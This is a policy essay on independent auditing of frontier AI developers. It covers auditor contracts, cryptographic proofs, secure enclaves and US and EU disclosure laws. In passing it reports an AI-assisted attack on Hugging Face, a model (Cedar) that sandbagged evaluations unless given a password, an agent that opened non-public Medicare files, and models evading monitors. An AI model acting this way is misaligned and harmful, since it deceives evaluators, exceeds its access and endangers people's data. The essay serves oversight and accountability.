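Money is another source of pressure. METR and Transluce don't accept payment from OpenAI for these assessments, although METR's team used about $400,000 of free computing credits in the Hugging Face investigation. By contrast, Anthropic will pay Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two companies already run a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such ties.

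Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They would use standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a poor auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies.

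Regular rotation would also keep auditors from growing too close to a company. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that banks get whole teams with rotating staff.

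But under Anthropic's current rules, replacing METR every two years could leave each new auditor with less freedom to publish, at first, than METR has now. The company told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with it. Each new auditor should therefore inherit its predecessor's right to publish. Replacing a few members of the auditing team at a time would also preserve some of the team's knowledge.

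### When the auditor can't warn anyone

An auditor might discover a danger to another company or to the public but be bound by contract to keep it secret. Reuters saw one contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The information developers regard as trade secrets can include evidence needed to judge a risk. In the pilot on OpenAI's monitoring software, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. They couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted.

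Newer agreements are better in this respect but still limit what auditors can publish. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo can, however, say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one, so a rule like this could have kept the most important findings from the public.

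The main remedy is to guarantee auditors the right to publish a verdict, even if the developer can remove some of the evidence. They should also be free to say that something is missing and whether it matters. Transluce can appeal redactions, first to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. That could help get a fault corrected, but it doesn't warn anyone outside OpenAI.

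An agreement should also let auditors privately alert anyone in immediate danger and publish the details after a fixed period, as in coordinated disclosure.

### When insiders leak

Developers worry that evaluators will take secrets to their rivals, and an evaluator who works for several companies could do so without meaning to. The added risk depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose each employee who knows it has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, each auditor is five times as likely to leak it, and all act independently. The chance of a leak is then

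1 − 0.999^*e* × 0.995^*a*

where *e* is the number of employees who know the secret and *a* is the number of auditors.

| Employees who know the secret | Chance of a leak without auditors | Chance with six auditors |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25.9% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 3.4% |

Sharing information with six auditors adds little to the risk of a leak if hundreds of employees already know it, as they do the results of most safety tests, but it multiplies the risk if only a few employees know it. A developer therefore has a better case for withholding from auditors the few facts that hardly any of its staff can see than for withholding everything it calls confidential.

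Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. An observer may prevent theft, but staff are less likely to speak frankly in front of one. A ban on simultaneous work would also reduce the already small supply of experienced evaluators. METR's arrangement at Anthropic has fewer drawbacks. The embedded team keeps its work from METR's other staff, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

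Efforts to stop leaks can also frighten employees. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A written rule protecting employees who answer an auditor's questions would help both sides know what is allowed.

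### When the public can't check the verdict

When an auditor finds a model acceptably safe on evidence the public can't see, readers have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. This is an improvement only if the auditor is more independent than the developer and able to judge the model's safety. Auditors' ability to do so is also in doubt. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators and AI companies agree that current methods can't ensure that systems always behave as people intend. Alex Mallen of Redwood says it is hard to make sure researchers can learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the settings they tested.

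An outside reviewer who sees the full text can partly answer this objection by telling readers whether the redacted passages matter. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope, and tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on evidence the public couldn't see.

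An auditor that writes the report and negotiates what to cut from the public version, as in the Hugging Face investigation, is judging a compromise it helped to make. A second organisation that took no part in the audit should compare the full and public versions. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels would also help, because readers of a report labelled AAL-1 would know that the auditor had relied heavily on the company's word.

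Readers can also check an auditor's past conclusions against what happened later, if the auditor publishes definite claims with dates. For example, an auditor might say that a company's monitors will probably catch a certain kind of misbehaviour over the next six months. If an incident then shows that the monitors missed it, readers can see that the auditor was wrong without seeing the evidence behind the claim.

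## Can a claim about a system be checked without revealing the system?

For some claims, technology can partly replace trust in an auditor. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a model got a certain score, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. A secure enclave is protected hardware that can test a hidden model on hidden questions.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

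A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that the result of a computation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. Suppose a bank's model has two secret weights, 3 and 5, and scores an applicant by

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Instead of the weights, the bank publishes 2^3 = 8 and 2^5 = 32. An applicant with *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1 gets a score of 11, and can check it by calculating

8^2 × 32^1 = 2,048 = 2^11

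If the bank had reported 12, the two sides wouldn't match. In this small example anyone can see that 8 is 2^3, but real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by an enormous prime number. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from that remainder to the weight. Real systems also mix in secret random numbers, because otherwise someone could try likely weights one at a time.

The score still reveals information about the weights. If another applicant with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 1 scores 8, the two can compare results and solve for both weights. "Zero-knowledge" means only that the proof reveals nothing beyond what can be learned from the published result.

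A neural network also has steps that aren't simple sums, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Proof systems therefore rewrite the whole computation as a long list of equations, which many of them encode as polynomials. Cheating on even one equation produces a different polynomial from the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a check at one random point out of *p* misses the cheating with a probability of at most

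*d* / *p*

If *d* is 10 million and *p* is about 10^76, *d*/*p* is about 1 in 10^69, so the checker can be almost certain of the result without repeating the computation.

### Proving a test score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to whole evaluations:

1. The developer turns the model into a list of equations and publishes a hash of the weights, which commits it to them.
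2. The developer runs the agreed test in the ordinary way and records the answers.
3. For each question, the developer generates a proof that the committed weights produce the recorded answer.
4. The developer combines the proofs and publishes the score.
5. Later, a user can challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produced a particular answer.

Without the last step, a developer could pass the test with one model and give its customers a cheaper one. Proving every answer would be slow, but random challenges can be enough. If the developer used the cheaper model for one answer in ten, 30 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it.

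In the fourth step, the developer chooses how much to reveal. If it publishes every answer, outsiders can work out things it didn't report, such as whether a facial recognition model does worse on women, but rivals could train a copy on those answers. Proving only the overall score prevents this copying, but it also keeps outsiders from working out what the developer didn't report. The developer could instead prove an error rate for each group, which would expose any such bias without releasing the answers.

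### How long proofs take

In 2024, South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove a single step of nanoGPT, a tiny language model with 250,000 weights. A language model takes one such step for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. By February 2026, *Jolt Atlas* reported a proof for a nanoGPT of the same size in about 14 seconds on a laptop.

*Sable* (2026), published in November, compares systems that handle much larger models. The table shows its figures converted to seconds of proving time per 1,000 tokens per billion weights.

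| System | Model tested | Seconds | Zero-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMa-2-13B | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | A large model that uses only some of its weights for each token | 0.56, counting only the weights in use | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48–0.75 | Not yet |

Some of the improvement comes from faster chips. At these rates, proving a test of 1,000 questions, each 1,000 tokens long, on a model with 13 billion weights would take about four and a half days with zkLLM and two hours with FlashProve. Proofs remain much slower on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reported in September that a proof for 16 tokens on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, took 526 seconds.

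Developers can save time by proving only a sample of a model's layers, which is the approach in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026). Its tests in September included a single run on Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers. If a developer had altered one layer, a check of eight random layers would have only a 10 per cent chance of including it. But the same check would be much more likely to expose a swap to an entirely different model, because every layer would have changed.

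Another shortcut makes checking faster but gives up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (March 2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. Proofs made with the paper's own method took 12 milliseconds to check, but each one includes some of the model's weights and activations. That may suit a model whose weights are already public, but a developer that wants to keep its weights secret would reveal a few more of them with every check.

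None of these systems hides the test from the developer. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) describes proofs that hide both the weights and the inputs, but whoever generates the proof must know both. A developer that sees the test questions could train its next model to answer them.

### How a secure enclave works

An enclave runs agreed code on data that neither party can read, and signs a statement of which code ran. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip, which let the chip sign statements that nobody can forge. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The company that owns the computer can switch the enclave off but can't read what is in it.

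The signed statement, called an attestation, contains a hash of the software that the enclave loaded. Before sending anything secret, each party compares this hash with the hash of the code it approved. To know what the code does, the parties also need its source and a build process that produces exactly the same file for everyone. Anyone can then rebuild the program and check whether the hashes match.

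In an audit, the developer hides the weights and the auditor hides the questions:

1. One side starts the enclave, and both check its attestation.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions.
3. Each side submits the code it needs and reviews the other's.
4. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test.
5. The enclave sends the result to whichever side the parties agreed on, then shuts down and deletes everything else.

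The third step is difficult because the code may contain trade secrets. If the developer hides part of it, the auditor can't be sure the hidden part won't send the questions out. Trask and colleagues' solution is to let hidden code use only approved operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data anywhere.

### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see their questions. AVERI, an auditing research institute led by Miles Brundage, used questions from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. No model had seen these questions before, and they covered subjects such as cyberattacks and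 self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

That assurance depends heavily on Google. The developers couldn't rebuild the model using only open-source components, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the exact operating system, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation.

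Enclaves normally protect data unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together to break in. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test. An independent cloud company would give the auditor more protection, but Google would then have to trust that company with its weights.

The public learned that the method works, but it learned little about the model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and that nobody published a safety score.

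### What enclave audits cost

| Date | Test | Model | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenMined, with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic | GPT-2, standing in for a secret model | 28 minutes, of which 71 seconds went on transferring data and running the test |
| June 2025 | University of Cambridge | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |
| June 2026 | Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion weights | 33–38% slower than without an enclave |
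| August 2026 | AVERI and Singapore's institute, with Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Under 5% extra computing, according to a 2023 Nvidia figure; not measured in the pilot |

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Cambridge team's enclave couldn't use a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for running language models. The same test cost $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU, so most of the extra cost came from the slower processors. The paper also says that enclaves couldn't yet span several GPUs. They now can, and Pour Demain's test used eight.

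As well as questioning the model, Pour Demain recorded its activations inside the enclave. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) attribute most of the slowdown to the recording tool, which required a slower way of running the model. Without the tool, the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by about 7 per cent. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave service, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

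Computing time may no longer be the main obstacle. In the 2024 pilot described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues), the participants spent almost all of the 28 minutes agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call and the test had only five rows of data. The Gemini team also found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

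### Weaknesses of the hardware

Everyone who relies on an enclave has to trust its chip's manufacturer. If the secret numbers leak, an attacker could forge attestations. The parties also have to trust whoever houses the running machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one manufacturer's enclaves, notes that researchers have broken the protection of current designs with special equipment and physical access. The design relies on the host not attempting this.

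The software can also contain mistakes, which an attestation wouldn't reveal because it only identifies the code the enclave loaded. Data can leak indirectly too. The 2024 pilot's organisers warned that the timing of messages between chips in large clusters might reveal something about the model.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, which makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose attackers have a 2 per cent chance of breaking each of three enclaves, independently of the others. Their chance of forging a matching result on all three is 0.0008 per cent, but the chance that at least one enclave leaks the weights or questions rises from 2 to 5.9 per cent. Repeating the audit therefore makes most sense when a wrong result would do more harm than a leak.

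### What a verified score leaves open

Both methods can show that a given model got a given score on a given test. South and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". Cedar, the model that imitated a weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, could have received a valid certificate for its low score. Hiding the questions makes the test's quality harder to judge, so someone independent of the auditor should review them.

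A developer could also test many models and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one leading company tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking before publishing the top score. If each version had a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, there would be a 75 per cent chance that at least one of the 27 passed. The published model's certificate would be valid, but nobody would learn about the other 26. To prevent this, the developer should have to register each model before testing it, and the log should include every run, including failures.

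The tested model may not be the one that people use. Schnabl and colleagues' design therefore runs the deployed model in an enclave too. The enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the public audit log, runs the model only if the two match, and attaches a signed statement to each answer. But a hash of the weights doesn't cover the hidden instructions and filters around the model, which can change its behaviour just as much, so the developer would have to commit to those as well.

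Even a small change to a model's weights can affect how it performs. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues' compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version. An enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the uncompressed one, but this doesn't show that they behave alike.

### Which questions need a person

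These methods suit questions that people can settle by running a fixed computation on data they trust:

| Question | What could be proved | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does a sepsis model work at this hospital? | Its missed cases and false alarms for each group, without the developer seeing patients or the hospital seeing weights | Whether the definition of sepsis is right and the records are accurate |
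| Has a company really found a software flaw? | That an attack works on the current version and fails when the hostile input is replaced with a harmless one | How serious the flaw is and when to publish it |
| Did a consultation count everyone's votes correctly? | That the published groups follow from the recorded votes and the announced rule | Whether the voters were real and the moderators fair |

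The consultation may be the easiest to start with, because proofs of small computations take little computing time. In 2024, South and colleagues proved the result of a simple regression model in 0.1 seconds. The hospital would be better off with an enclave, since the developer would otherwise have to see the patients' records to generate the proof.

Neither method explains why a model behaves as it does. An enclave can run white-box tools, but somebody has to decide what to look for and interpret the results. Investigations also change direction, as the one into the attack on Hugging Face did, and nobody can write a test for something they don't yet suspect. In an enclave, each new line of inquiry could require another code review, and each extra result could reveal a little more about the model. An investigator who doesn't yet know what went wrong still needs to read transcripts, question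 staff and ask for evidence that nobody had thought to include.

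## What must AI developers disclose by law, and what may they withhold?

The outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Laws in three American states and the European Union now require some disclosure, mostly of documents about a model, such as accounts of how the developer tests for danger and what the tests found. None of these laws requires a developer to publish the model's weights, activations or reasoning traces.

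### What developers have to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

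Developers must also publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. A smaller company's report can contain little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large company must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control. The law therefore doesn't cover a hospital model that misses sepsis or a consultation that loses a minority's opinion, even if the failure is severe.

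New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three laws a de facto national standard because the leading developers will operate in all three states.

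The EU's AI Act applies to more models. Once a general-purpose model's training exceeds 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Unlike the three state laws, the Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, they give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model and publish a shorter version if this is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

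### What only the government sees

Large developers in all three states must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also report "critical safety incidents". Both kinds of report are exempt from the states' public records laws. The California Legislature justified its exemption by saying that releasing such reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

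| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later | Commission able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| The public sees | Framework; report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content; shortened risk reports where needed |
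| Only the government sees | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The same | The same | Fuller risk reports; incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer decides, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe so | 2–15 days under the code, depending on severity |
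| Who checks redactions | No outside auditor | No outside auditor | An annual auditor | The AI Office |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under the state laws, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. A developer could therefore not have to report a theft until someone was hurt, by which time nobody could recall the copies. The European code counts the loss of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which developers have to report within five days.

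The public will learn about incidents mainly from annual reports that combine and anonymise them, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Few companies are large frontier developers, so a detailed account of one incident could identify the company, just as a hospital table with very small groups can identify a patient. But other developers would learn nothing from a vague account. Being identified also harms a company much less than it harms a patient.

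### Who can check a redaction?

All three states let a developer redact its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

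In California, no one outside the company routinely sees that full text. The five-year rule preserves it as evidence for a dispute, and the attorney general can sue over a document that breaks the rules, but first needs some reason to suspect a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

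California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people in the company. Outside evaluators aren't on that list, so this part of the law wouldn't clearly protect someone dismissed for communicating with them. Two former OpenAI employees believe they were dismissed for this reason. Other Californian labour law might protect people in that position.

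New York uses the same redaction rule, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes that this office and the attorney general can both enforce parts of it. But lawmakers dropped independent audits and whistleblower protections during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

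Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law, and must judge whether the developer complied with the law's main disclosure section. That section contains the redaction rule, so the auditor can decide whether a redaction was necessary. The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and take no notes or copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

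The weak point is the audit report itself. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and it sends officials the redacted copy too. Even if officials ask for access to the report, the Illinois legislation lets the developer redact it. If the auditor writes that the developer removed a bad test result without good reason, the developer could claim that this sentence also reveals a trade secret. The next auditor could object, but perhaps not until a year later. Illinois could close this gap by guaranteeing auditors the right to say publicly whether redactions affected their conclusions, as some evaluators' contracts already do.

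The audit also checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer that follows an undemanding one could get a good report even if its systems are unsafe.

In Europe, a regulator, the AI Office, receives the developer's report and can check it against the shorter public version. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand further documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to its source code if necessary. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million. A large developer could treat the American penalties as a minor expense, since SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation and the bill the Illinois Senate passed allowed $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

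These laws combine public reports, confidential reports to officials, and independent audits to hold developers to account. Anyone can look for faults in a public report, but the developer wrote it. A confidential report can include more, but the public can't tell whether officials read it or acted on it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's audits as a move from self-reported disclosure to independent verification. Audits are the best of the three for checking whether the documents are true, although the public will again read an edited version.

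### Models used inside the company

Some of the most dangerous uses of a model may happen before it is released, or even if it never is. A developer might use a model to write the code that trains its successor, and a flawed or compromised model could insert weaknesses that users would never see. SB 53 requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use but doesn't list what they should contain. The European code calls for a description of how developers have used a model, including to develop and oversee other models, but it also gives little detail.

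In April 2026, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues proposed a list of information for developers to disclose in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Their proposal covers any model that does sensitive work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can also use it. They concede that disclosing each category of information carries risks.

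| Information | Example | Risk they concede | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Share of computing power used to run internal models | Reveals research strategy and may push rivals to speed up | Publish rough or delayed figures and give exact ones to auditors or regulators |
| Use | Tasks the models do and how long they work without human direction | Reveals working methods and invites criticism | Publish a general description and give the details to trusted outsiders |
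| Safety measures | How the developer monitors its models and has tested the monitors | Exposes weaknesses to attackers, or to a model trying to evade control | Publish how the developer trains for good behaviour, and restrict details of the monitors |
| Governance | Forbidden uses and who has access | Discourages a developer from looking for problems it would have to report | Let outsiders carry out confidential reviews |

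Charnock and colleagues would update the report after any significant change in how the company uses its models, and at least every 90 days. They recognise that the full list may be too much at first, so they pick out four items that should be useful at little cost:

- which worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones;
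- what safety measures are in place;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The last two words matter because a company could truthfully report that experts review every change when they only glance at most of them.

Their replies on security are convincing, because a regulator can learn how a monitor works without attackers learning it too. Their replies on reputation are weaker, and they admit that a confidential report can still alarm the regulator who reads it. But a regulator alarmed by bad practices is doing its job, so this is hardly a reason to withhold the report.

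They also acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify these reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because false claims would remain on record. This seems too optimistic. A false claim on record is exposed only if contrary evidence comes out, and outsiders are least likely to find such evidence about internal use. A company in a close race also has a reason to understate a problem that might slow it down.

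Direct testing is a better safeguard. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A written summary of the same systems might have omitted them all, because Anthropic may not have known about them. Illinois's auditors will at least be able to check whether a developer sent its summaries and whether its public statements about risk were misleading.

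### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later.

A 72-hour deadline would have required earlier notice regardless of when OpenAI found out. A 15-day deadline would have too, unless OpenAI found out on or after 26 August. But probably none of the three American laws would have applied. New York's and Illinois's weren't yet in force, and all three define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way. Opening files doesn't meet that definition unless the episode caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, or the agent deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Even if one of the laws had applied, OpenAI would have had to tell an American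 state, not Australia.

Under the European code, OpenAI would have had five days to report the intrusion after learning of the model's involvement, if the code covered the model and the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. The report would have gone to the AI Office, which might not have passed it on. Data breach laws wouldn't necessarily have helped either. Australia's law puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the personal information, in this case the government, which couldn't report an intrusion it didn't know about.

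The law is missing a rule that developers must tell the owner of any system their AI agent breaks into. The owner needs to know when the intrusion happened, which account or address the agent used and which files it opened. A developer can share this without revealing the model's weights or design. The owner can then close the gap, check for other intruders and warn anyone whose data was exposed. The developer should notify the owner within 72 hours, even if it doesn't yet know why the agent broke in. It can wait to publish an account of the intrusion until the owner has fixed the weakness.

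A shorter deadline wouldn't have reduced the delay of at least a month between the intrusion and its discovery, because all these deadlines start only when the developer learns something. New York's and Illinois's wording is slightly stricter than California's, because the deadline starts once the developer knows enough to suspect an incident, so the developer can't gain time by postponing a formal decision. But that wording still doesn't require the developer to look for incidents. A developer's published framework could state how soon it reviews the logs of agents with internet access, and an auditor could then check whether it does so on time.

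### Can secrecy rules defeat accountability?

Legal scholars argued that the draft of the EU's AI Act was mainly about secrecy, despite its language of transparency. They distinguished between showing people original documents and giving them an account of their contents. Whoever writes the account decides what to leave out, and readers can't check it. In their view, laws that accept such accounts in place of the documents let a developer appear transparent while still withholding information.

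They illustrate the stakes with a Dutch scandal in which tax authorities used an algorithm to help assess childcare benefit claims. The algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Some wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and authorities took thousands of children into care. People who challenged the decisions were told that officials couldn't access the algorithm's inputs.

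The scholars accept that most citizens can't understand much of the raw technical records. But journalists, researchers and campaigners can, and they can alert a parliament or a court on behalf of those affected. Secrecy rules that keep the records from these groups as well as the general public remove that protection.

Much of this criticism applies to the American laws. Nearly everything they make public is a framework or a summary written by the developer, and journalists cannot see the incident reports. Elected representatives have no automatic right to see the reports either. California's officials may pass an incident report to the legislature, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets. Protecting a company's trade secrets could therefore delay a legislature's inquiry into a disaster.

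Developers have good reasons not to publish an unrepaired flaw, the exact settings of a filter or a valuable training method, but none of these reasons justifies hiding the information from everyone who could hold them to account. The scholars' criticism is most persuasive where no independent party sees the unredacted original, as with redactions in California.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues that many conflicts between disclosure and secrecy can still be avoided. It describes the industry as opaque in basic areas, including how developers acquire data, how they test models before release and what effects the models have afterwards. A developer could disclose a good deal about each without helping an attacker or a competitor. For example, it could publish how many incidents it found, how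 long it took to discover them and how many it has fixed.

This argument will weaken as developers make the easy disclosures and only difficult ones remain. Lawmakers could prepare by requiring developers to label each redaction as commercial or security-related. The state laws currently allow redactions for either reason and let developers explain their reasons in general terms.

Developers should also publish redacted passages once the reason for removing them has gone. SB 53 requires a developer to keep the full text for five years, but never requires it to publish the missing passages. For example, if a developer removes the description of a flaw because attackers could use it, it should restore the description once it has fixed the flaw.
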